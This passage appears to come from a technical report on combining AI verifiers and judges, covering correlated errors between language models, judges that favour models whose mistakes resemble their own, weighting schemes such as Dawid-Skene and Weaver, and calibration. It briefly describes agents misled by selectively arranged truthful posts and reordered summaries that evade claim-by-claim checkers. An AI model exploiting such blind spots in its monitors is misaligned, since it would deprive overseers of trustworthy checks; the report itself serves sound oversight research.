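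Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies of a model see each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the shared error was about the same. Near-unanimity after a discussion therefore doesn't show that the group has moved closer to the truth.

### Agreement between different models

A second model can correct errors that the first one repeats, as long as it does not make them too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues checked this on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. The 60% rate of matching wrong answers in the previous section comes from the smaller leaderboard, where every question has four options. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if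 they had guessed at random among the wrong options. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models had the most similar errors. Models gave matching wrong answers more often if they shared a company or an architecture. More accurate models also did so, even after allowing for these factors. On the smaller leaderboard, the regression implies that two models from different companies with average accuracy choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both err. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

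*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models often agree simply because they are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 81.3% of four-option questions. If they match on 88%, the score is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. The correction is the same as in Cohen's kappa, except that chance agreement is calculated from the models' accuracy. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives every option, so that two models that narrowly prefer different answers do not count as completely different.

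It is less clear why more accurate models make more similar errors. They may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training text. They also answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors may be mostly on questions with a plausible wrong answer.

Mistakes in the answer key could also produce the pattern. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions and two models answer all of these correctly, so both are marked wrong with the same answer. If each model scores 70% and their other errors are independent, the faulty key accounts for a fifth of the questions that both appear to miss. If each scores 95%, it accounts for about 96% of them. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their own benchmark for such mistakes and flagged 5.5% of the questions. Removing these changed the models' common error by only about 5%, so the answer key was not the main cause there.

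Similar errors also distort the verdicts of a model acting as a judge. If the judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, it accepts a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake, and it rejects a correct one whenever its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges accordingly overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. After allowing for the accuracy of the models being marked, all nine judges still gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own.

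Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and there is less evidence on newer ones. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10. About five matches would be expected from how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be chance. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.20 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 scored 0.27 against its own second answer, and two human readers scored 0.04 against each other. These scores measure similarity rather than correctness, but they suggest that a rival company's model may be only slightly more independent than a second run of the same model.

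The clearest results for recent models come from a benchmark of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option questions. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may overstate the similarity if the average includes questions that only one model missed, because a single wrong answer always matches itself.

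The models were right 75% of the time on average, and fifteen independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions. The models' majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority outvoted a correct answer on about 14% of them. The models' answers also grouped by ability rather than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

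Choosing different models would not have prevented some of the shared errors. A few of the hardest questions referred to a document missing from the prompt or to a court ruling issued after the models' training. Models also tended to miss questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above". Agreement is least trustworthy in cases like these, where every model lacks the same information or the same feature of the question leads them all to a wrong answer.

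### Measuring shared errors without an answer key

A user checking new answers has no answer key, so they cannot count shared errors directly. Gorbett and colleagues studied how much shared error can still be detected without one. They had 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge claims from five datasets as true or false.

They use the method from the previous section, which counts the pairs of opposite claims where two judges each accept both. If this happens in 6 of 100 pairs, false agreement is at least 6%.

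Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone cannot establish a higher minimum. Suppose that in four more of the 100 pairs, there is just one claim that both judges accept. False agreement is 10% if all four of those claims are false and 6% if they are all true. The judges' verdicts are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside information about which claims are true.

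With the models' yes-or-no answers, the minimum accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, mostly because the models said yes too readily and so accepted both claims. Once Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for this, it accounted for 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted after the adjustment were false, but the method could establish only that at least 2% to 11% were. On simple factual statements, such as comparisons of numbers, fewer than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false.

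The study also explains why pairing models from different families barely reduced false agreement. About half of the false agreement was overlap that independent errors would produce, and the other half was extra overlap due to correlation. Among families with more than one model, switching from same-family to mixed pairs reduced the extra overlap from 4.9% of false claims to 3.8%. The independent part stayed at about 5% because the switch didn't make the models more accurate. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a user would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

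Improving accuracy had a larger effect. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a model's judgment from its internal activations. Using probes instead of the models' yes-or-no answers lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the drop was in the independent part, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlated part fell from 4.0% to 3.7%.

Agreed claims can also be ranked by how likely they are to be shared errors. One method ranks them by how close the less certain of the two probes came to the borderline between true and false. Its AUROC was 0.71 with one type of probe and 0.77 with the other, so a reviewer with limited time could start with the agreed claims on which a probe was least certain. All these tests used fixed claims from existing datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may overlap more when one model checks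 text that another wrote.

### Disagreement as a warning

Correlated errors limit what agreement can prove, but disagreement can still be a good warning that an answer is wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested two versions of this idea. In the simpler version, a second model answers the same question and a program checks whether the two answers match.

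In the other version, the second model only processes the first model's answer. Language models assign a probability to each possible next token, a small piece of text. If the first model's answer gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, a verifier that gives "1941" a high probability will give "1942" a low one. Gorbett and Jana measure surprise as 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the verifier assigns to the answer's tokens. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02), or 10. If both probabilities were 0.9, it would be about 1.1. Scoring an answer this way takes much less computation than having the verifier write its own.

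They compared both signals with the first model's own uncertainty about its answer. The table gives the AUROC for some of their pairs, which here is the chance that a wrong answer looks more suspicious than a correct one. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, TriviaQA has trivia questions (here with a passage to read), and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. The percentages are each model's accuracy on the benchmark.

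| Benchmark | Model checked | Verifier | Model's own uncertainty | Verifier's surprise | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OLMo 7B (56%) | Qwen 7B (72%) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| MMLU | Gemma 270M (24%) | Qwen 0.5B (42%) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | OLMo 7B (51%) | Qwen 7B (65%) | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B (54%) | Qwen 7B (90%) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B (54%) | Llama 3 8B (61%) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
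| GSM8K | Gemma 270M (5%) | Qwen 0.5B (24%) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Comparing the two answers worked best on arithmetic, with an average AUROC of 0.90, against 0.76 to 0.79 on the other benchmarks. Two models that get a word problem wrong can give many different numbers, so their wrong answers rarely match. The verifier's surprise was most useful on MMLU, where it averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the model's own uncertainty. On TriviaQA, surprise was on average less informative than the model's own uncertainty. One reason may be that the wording of a correct answer can raise the verifier's surprise.

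Both signals depend on how accurate the verifier is. Comparing Mistral 7B's arithmetic answers with those of verifiers that were right 90%, 84% and 61% of the time gave AUROCs of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.82. On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found that surprise did not work better when the verifier was much more accurate than the model it checked, and they concluded that a different model of similar ability is good enough. But their results for individual pairs suggest that the verifier must still be fairly accurate on the subject, since every verifier with an accuracy above 60% had an AUROC of at least 0.69 and every weaker one had at most 0.58.

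The signal can fail completely when two models have the same gaps in their knowledge. Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B were 64% and 65% accurate on TriviaQA with a passage. Qwen's surprise at Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, so it tended to be slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same questions.

These results favour external checking, but they come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and every verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. Someone with a verifier that is right 90% of the time and a model that is right 54% of the time would usually do better to take the verifier's answer. This study did not test the harder case of checking the best available model, for which every verifier is weaker.

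### Agreement with sources, claim by claim

A database or a document may correct errors that all models share, because its contents do not depend on the models. Checking a long answer against a source usually takes three steps. A language model splits the answer into short claims that can each be true or false, a search finds relevant passages, and a model decides whether the passages support each claim. The agreement score is the share of claims that are supported, so an answer with 17 of its 20 claims supported would score 0.85. FactScore, a widely used method from 2023, works this way.

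The model that compares claims with passages can also make mistakes. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims with the subjects' Wikipedia articles. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted by the article. The researchers reviewed these 20 and overturned 15, because the article either supported the claim or did not settle it. The sample is small, and the researchers reviewed only the claims marked as contradicted, so the result shows that Sonnet rejected claims too readily but not how often it accepted unsupported ones.

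Scores can be more reliable for comparing models than for judging single claims, because some errors average out. Manrique and colleagues also asked their 15 models 737 legal questions that required written answers. Two AI judges compared the facts in each answer with a reference answer by a legal expert. Human experts scored a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, and they ranked the models in nearly the same order as the AI judges did (correlation above 0.88). No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness.

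The same study had AI judges rate how directly each answer addressed the question. Models with higher ratings tended to have lower correctness scores (a correlation of −0.46), so a verifier that rewards relevance could favor the less accurate models.

Judging every claim correctly would still not catch every misleading text, because a text can mislead through the way it connects true statements. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example in which Mike is violent, he and his partner Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with another man, John. Telling the same events with the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence.

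Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent text that presented the events in the shuffled order. Each summary had four such versions, from heavily to barely rearranged. Annotators read 200 of the texts and found that at least 96% at every level of rearrangement differed in meaning from the original, and that nearly all kept the individual events intact.

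FactScore was no better than chance at separating the misleading texts from the accurate summaries, with an AUROC of 0.50. This is a limit of the method. The two texts contain the same claims, so a checker that scores each claim separately should give them the same score, however good the model's verdicts are. Methods that checked whole sentences did only slightly better, at 0.52 to 0.57.

Reading the whole text at once helped a little. GPT-4o mini, the best model Zheng and colleagues tried, had an average AUROC of 0.64 when it compared the full text with the source, with 0.69 on the most heavily shuffled texts and 0.59 on the least shuffled. This result is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4o mini was small even in 2025 and a stronger model might follow the order of events much better. Zheng and colleagues also designed a checker that verifies the order of events as well as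 the claims. It beat existing claim-by-claim methods by over 8%, but it addresses only one way of misleading with true statements.

A verifier can also miss deception that works by leaving things out. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies AI agents that read a feed of accurate posts selected and arranged to suggest a false conclusion. A verifier that checks each claim separately would have no reason to reject any of the posts. To catch the deception, a verifier would have to judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion, and it might need evidence that the feed leaves out.

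## Methods for combining verifiers, and how they performed

When verifiers disagree about an answer, the user needs a rule for combining their verdicts. A majority vote counts every verdict equally. Other methods give more weight to more accurate verifiers, and some can estimate which ones those are without labelled answers. These methods can help a lot when verifiers differ in accuracy, but they help little when the verifiers make the same mistakes.

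### Three verifiers that disagree

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Verifier A judges 90% of the answers correctly, verifiers B and C each judge 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. B and C accept an answer that A rejects.

A majority vote accepts it, even though a majority of these three is right less often than A alone, as the section on theory showed.

Log-odds weighting takes each verifier's accuracy into account. When a verifier accepts, the method multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the verifier's odds of being right, and when it rejects, the method divides by them. A's odds of being right are 9 (0.9/0.1), and B's and C's are 1.5 (0.6/0.4). If the odds start even, and B and C accept while A rejects, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 / 9 = 0.25, or a 20% chance that the answer is correct, so the method rejects it. Adding the logarithms of the odds for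 acceptances and subtracting them for rejections gives the same result, with a fixed weight of 2.2 for A and 0.4 each for B and C.

Verifier A outweighs B and C combined, so the weighted vote always matches A's verdict. B and C affect only the confidence, which is 95% if all three accept the answer and 80% if only A does. With three verifiers, a weighted vote always gives the same verdicts as either a single verifier or a majority vote. With more verifiers, it can be more accurate than both. If one verifier is right 90% of the time and four others 70%, a majority vote is right on 89.0% of answers and a weighted vote on 91.7%.

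Many verifiers are more accurate on correct answers than on wrong ones, or the reverse, so their acceptances and rejections need different weights. If a verifier accepts a share *s* of correct answers and *f* of wrong ones, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by *s*/*f*, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). For a verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, an acceptance multiplies the odds by 9.5 and a rejection divides them by 18.

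Log-odds weighting requires the verifiers' accuracies, which are often unknown. The Dawid-Skene model, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, estimates the accuracies and the true answers in turn. Suppose A, B and C check 100 answers. All three agree on 34, A disagrees with the other two on 18, and B and C each stand alone on 24. These are the counts to expect from their real accuracies, but the method sees only the counts. A simplified version works as follows:

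1. Treat the majority verdict as the truth. A matches it on 82 answers, and B and C on 76 each.
2. Use these figures as accuracies in log-odds weighting. When A stands alone, its chance of being right comes out at 31%.
3. Estimate the accuracies again, this time using the probabilities from step 2 instead of the majority verdict. A's estimated accuracy is now 78%, and B's and C's are 70%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. In the sixth round, A's chance of being right when it stands alone reaches 51%, so the method starts to side with A. The estimates then slowly approach the true 90% and 60%.

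This version assumes that half of the answers are correct and that each verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. The full model drops both assumptions but still assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent given the true answer.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement rates

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, calculate the accuracies directly from how often pairs of judges agree. As before, two judges with accuracies *a* and *b* and independent errors agree on a yes-or-no question with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Setting this equal to the observed agreement rate and rearranging gives:

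2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. In the example, A agrees with B on 58 answers and with C on 58, and B agrees with C on 52. The left-hand sides of the equations are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64, so A's accuracy is 90%.

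An accuracy of 10% would also solve the equation. If every judge reversed every verdict, they would agree just as often, so agreement rates cannot distinguish a good panel from one that gives the opposite verdicts. The method has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

Shared errors do more damage and can make the best verifier look like the worst. Suppose B and C are still right 60% of the time, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.5, while A's errors remain independent of theirs. B and C then agree on 76% of answers instead of 52%, and the same calculation puts A's accuracy at 61% and B's and C's at 86%. When A disagrees with both, it is right 84% of the time, but log-odds weighting with these estimates puts the probability that A is right at 4%.

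Platanios, Blum and Mitchell point out that when judges' errors are not independent, there are always fewer equations than unknowns. Three judges have seven unknown error rates (three for single judges, three for pairs that err together and one for all three), but agreement can be measured for only four groups. They therefore choose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow.

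They tested this on classifiers that decide whether a phrase names, for example, a river or an animal. Pairs of classifiers erred together roughly nine times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With three classifiers and the independence assumption, the estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible values. With four classifiers and the relaxed assumption, they were off by 0.5 points on average, and the method ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. On a harder task, matching brain scans to passages of a story, the estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 with four.

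The relaxed method would still get the example above wrong. It would choose accuracies of 61%, 86% and 86% with independent errors, because they fit the observed agreement perfectly. Ruling them out takes information other than agreement. A later paper also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical constraints. If one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one is wrong, however often they agree elsewhere.

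*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) accepts the general equations but calls their use with independent judges "flawed and logically inconsistent". It also objects that a single agreement rate leaves out information contained in the full pattern of votes.

### Weaver

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that applies these ideas to language models. A model writes 100 answers to each question, and the verifiers pick one. A perfect verifier would succeed whenever at least one of the 100 answers was correct. The paper defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between a perfect verifier's success rate and that of the real verifiers.

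In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers. The 33 verifiers were open models of up to about 72 billion parameters. Some were judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict, and the rest were reward models, which score how good an answer is. Weaver puts all the scores on the same scale, then turns each into an acceptance or a rejection using a cut-off chosen from labelled answers to about 1% of the questions.

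Weaver then discards verifiers that give the same verdict on nearly every answer. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, it drops any verifier that accepts fewer than 20% or more than 80% of them. If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops only those that accept more than 80%, since a good verifier should reject most answers. If more than 80% are correct, it drops only those that accept fewer than 20%. In one test, dropping verifiers at both extremes raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

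For the remaining verifiers, Weaver estimates *s*, the chance of accepting a correct answer, and *f*, the chance of accepting an incorrect one, without labels for most answers. A single verifier should accept *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* of the answers, where *p* is the share that are correct. Two verifiers that err independently should both accept *ps*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *p*)*f*₁*f*₂ of them. Weaver takes *p* from the labelled set, finds the values of *s* and *f* that best fit the observed acceptance rates, and uses them to weight the verdicts. It then picks the answer with the highest estimated probability of being correct.

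| Method of choosing an answer | Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Accuracy on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Average score from ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% | 81.0% |

Weaver closed 79% of the gap between choosing the most common answer and using a perfect verifier. With smaller models, of about 8 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 70.0%. A perfect verifier would have reached 97.4%, so Weaver closed only about a third of the gap. Part of that gap may be impossible to close, because most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a weak model that answers a question 100 times will often pick the right option by luck.

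In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested Weaver independently. For each of 26 design tasks, such as laying out a dorm room or a book cover, GPT-5.4 wrote 50 programs to check whether a layout met the description. A user labelled about ten layouts per task. The researchers measured the combined verdicts by F1, which is high only if most accepted layouts are good and most good layouts are accepted. Weaver had the best F1 on 18 of the tasks. It averaged 0.84 on room layouts and 0.79 on posters, compared with 0.79 and 0.62 for a majority vote.

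Weaver's advantage disappeared when the verifiers were language models judging the layouts directly. In four such comparisons, it tied with a majority vote once and did worse three times. Weaver's own filter also did not remove enough of the unreliable programs, so Zhang, Jones and colleagues had to remove them by testing the programs on the labelled layouts.

The majority vote counted every program equally, so it did badly on tasks where overly strict programs, which rejected good layouts, outnumbered the good ones. On one poster task its F1 was 0.06, while the single program that did best on the labelled layouts scored 0.95.

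### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found much smaller gains from combining judges. The judges were nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Each judge decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the correct answer was the most common choice among 100 people.

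The average correlation between the judges' errors (phi) was 0.391. By the previous section's formula for *k* judges, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × phi), the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five of them were worth 1.96. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number of independent votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, but identifying that judge would require labelled answers.

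All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Unanimity was therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it would have been if the judges had erred independently. Independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items, rather than 9.1%.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall. Dawid-Skene did best on one dataset, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, but it lowered accuracy on the main dataset from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items gave 72.2%. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the shortfall on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

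Choosing more varied judges did not help either. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to err on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models" from two vendors, which are cheaper and faster. The two kinds of judge still made correlated errors, and passing difficult cases from one to the other helped little.

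Two features of the study may make the panel look worse than it was. The answer key is a popular vote, so on ambiguous items a judge marked wrong may have sided with a reasonable minority. However, even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67. The effective number also measures how much the votes overlap, not the panel's accuracy. It stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 across all the tests, while accuracy ranged from 69% to 93%.

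### Why Weaver gained so much more

The 79% for Weaver and the 11% for Kohli's panel measure different gaps. Weaver's gap runs from the model's most common answer, which uses no verifier, to perfect selection among the 100 answers. Kohli's runs from a majority vote of capable judges to what the same judges would achieve if their errors were independent. A method could do well on Weaver's measure simply by finding a few good verifiers.

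Weaver also had more bad verifiers to give less weight to. The accuracy of its larger verifiers varied by about 29 percentage points on a typical benchmark, while the error rates of Kohli's judges were all between 28% and 36%. When judges are nearly equal in accuracy, the best weights are nearly equal too, so a weighted vote gives almost the same verdicts as a majority vote.

The verifiers' errors probably overlapped less as well. The average correlation between the scores of Weaver's verifiers was only about 0.03, although this can't be compared directly with Kohli's 0.391 because it describes raw scores, not errors. Verifiers that all tracked correctness closely would have correlated scores, so a figure near zero also suggests that many of Weaver's produced mostly noise, which is what weighting and discarding verifiers remove best.

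The layout study fits this explanation. Weaver helped when it combined 50 programs of very uneven quality, but not when it combined a few language models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues likewise found that each additional verifier helped less than the one before, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Before building an elaborate weighting scheme, it is therefore worth measuring on labelled cases how much the verifiers differ in accuracy and how often they fail together.

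### Questions that every model fails

If every model in a group gets a question wrong, no vote or weighting that picks one of their answers can get it right. Likewise, if every verifier accepts a wrong answer, no weighted vote will reject it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models in a group get the same question wrong.

The largest test covered 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have exceeded 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, about 11 points below that limit. Because the estimate rests on only 17 problems, the true share of problems that all the models fail could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

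Researchers usually report how correlated the errors of two models are. Chen calculated how often all 67 models should fail together, given the correlation of every pair, and the answer was 2.3%, less than half the real figure. Correlations between pairs can't settle the matter, as an example with three judges and four questions shows:

| Question | Who errs in case 1 | Who errs in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
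| 1 | A and B | A |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | B and C | C |
| 4 | Nobody | A, B and C |

Each judge errs on two questions and each pair errs together on one, so the pairwise figures are the same in both cases. But in case 1 the three judges are never all wrong on the same question, while in case 2 they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Chen's explanation is that all the models fail on the same small share of questions. As a group grows, the predicted rate of joint failure falls towards zero, but the real rate cannot fall below that share. The prediction matches the real rate for two models, but for all 67 the real rate was about 2.5 times the prediction from a simpler version of the calculation that used only the average correlation.

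The ceiling also depends on the question format. Each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested. When Chen removed the options from a set of 79 GPQA questions, there were 10 that no tested model answered correctly. In a large group, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, so a high ceiling on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that any model knew the answer.

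A large potential gain from combining models may also be hard to achieve. On a mix of easier benchmarks, perfectly choosing which of 15 models to trust on each question would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points. Chen tried four ways of predicting that choice, and none captured more than 9% of the gain. Across all groups of three models, a majority vote was on average 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on the easier questions and 10 points less accurate on harder ones. But when the three models were about equally accurate, their vote beat a vote among three answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points.

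### Turning a combined score into a probability

Log-odds weighting gives probabilities that are too extreme when verifiers share errors, because it counts the same evidence several times. Suppose three copies of a verifier that is right 80% of the time all accept an answer. The method multiplies the odds by 4 three times and gives a probability of 98%, although the true figure is still 80%.

The usual remedy is to fit the scores to labelled cases. In the simplest version, the user groups past answers by score and replaces each score with the share of answers in that group that were correct. On Kohli's main dataset, this would turn a unanimous verdict into a probability of about 91% and any other majority verdict into about 63%. With more data, isotonic regression is a common choice. It fits a step-shaped curve that never falls as the score rises.

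In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) fit such a curve without correctness labels. They ask a model each question twice and record whether the answers match. From the matches across many questions, they estimate how often the model repeats an answer to which it gave a certain score. A mathematical guarantee covers how well the resulting confidence predicts the model's agreement with itself, but not how well it predicts correctness. The gap between self-consistency and correctness was large for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. The method substantially improved calibration for correctness across nine reasoning models and five tasks, but checking whether it does so on a new task requires labelled cases.

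Some users need only a cut-off above which they can trust a verdict. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets one for language models that compare two texts. The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, such as 10%. The method starts at the strictest cut-off and moves down. At each cut-off, it counts how often the model disagreed with people on the labelled cases above it, then calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for chance. It stops before this limit exceeds the chosen rate.

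If the judge disagrees with people on 5 of 100 labelled cases above a confidence cut-off, the upper limit on its disagreement rate is about 9.1% (at 90% confidence). This is below the 10% maximum, so the cut-off is acceptable. With 6 disagreements, the limit is just over 10%, and the method would keep the previous, stricter cut-off. Cases below the final cut-off go to a stronger judge, and the method abstains if no judge is confident enough.

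Jung and colleagues estimate a judge's confidence by showing it examples of different people's preferences and checking whether its verdict stays the same. They tested the method on summaries, using 500 labelled cases, a target of 90% agreement and a chain of three judges from Mistral-7B up to GPT-4. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it met the target 90.8% of the time and gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases. Choosing GPT-4's confidence cut-off from the observed disagreement rate, without allowing for chance, gave verdicts on slightly more cases (57.7%) but met the target only 47.5% of the time.

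The guarantee covers only agreement with the majority of human annotators, who can be wrong. It applies to the accepted verdicts as a group, so a single verdict just above the cut-off may be much less reliable than the average.

Labelled cases can also correct a measured pass rate. Since a verifier accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones, the share of answers it accepts differs from the share that are correct. Rearranging the equation for a single verifier that Weaver uses gives:

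share correct = (pass rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers (*s*) and 10% of wrong ones (*f*), a pass rate of 14.25% on a set of hard questions means that (0.1425 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 5%, of the answers are correct. The estimate is sensitive to errors in *f*. If the verifier really accepts 12% of wrong answers, the share correct is only 2.7%. Errors matter more for weak verifiers, because the formula divides by *s* − *f*. When that difference is 0.2, a 2-point error in the pass rate becomes a 10-point error in the estimate.

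A verifier can reduce the number of human labels needed to measure a model's accuracy. But if the verifier is no more capable than the model, no method of correcting the verifier's bias can cut that number by more than half, according to a theorem cited by Kohli that Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in 2025. An evaluation that would need 1,000 human labels without a verifier would still need at least 500 with such a verifier. The limit matters most for the newest models, because a more capable verifier may not exist for them.

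### When the questions change

All of these methods assume that new questions resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues' guarantee, for example, requires both to come from the same distribution. If the questions become harder, a cut-off that used to give 90% agreement may give much less, and the verifier's output may not show the drop.

If the share of correct answers changes but *s* and *f* stay the same, the user can estimate the new share from the pass rate and recalculate the positive predictive value. But *s* and *f* often change too, for example when a stronger model writes the answers. The correction then uses outdated error rates, which only new labels can update.

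A change in the pass rate is a useful warning, but the pass rate can also hold steady while accepted answers become less reliable. For example, if the share of correct answers falls from 50% to 40% while the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts rises from 10% to 24%, the pass rate stays at about 52%, but the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 90% to about 73%. Checking a small random sample of accepted answers by hand would reveal this drop.

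### Majority vote or unanimous acceptance

A user who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might require every verifier to accept an answer. Whether this works better than a majority vote depends on how the verifiers err. The table compares the two rules for three verifiers that each accept 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, on hard questions where 5% of the answers are correct. In the rows with shared errors, half of the wrong answers that each verifier accepts are also accepted by the other two.

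| Rule | Errors on wrong answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Independent | 99% | 2.8% | 65% |
| All three | Independent | 86% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Majority | Shared | 99% | 5.8% | 48% |
| All three | Shared | 86% | 5.0% | 47% |

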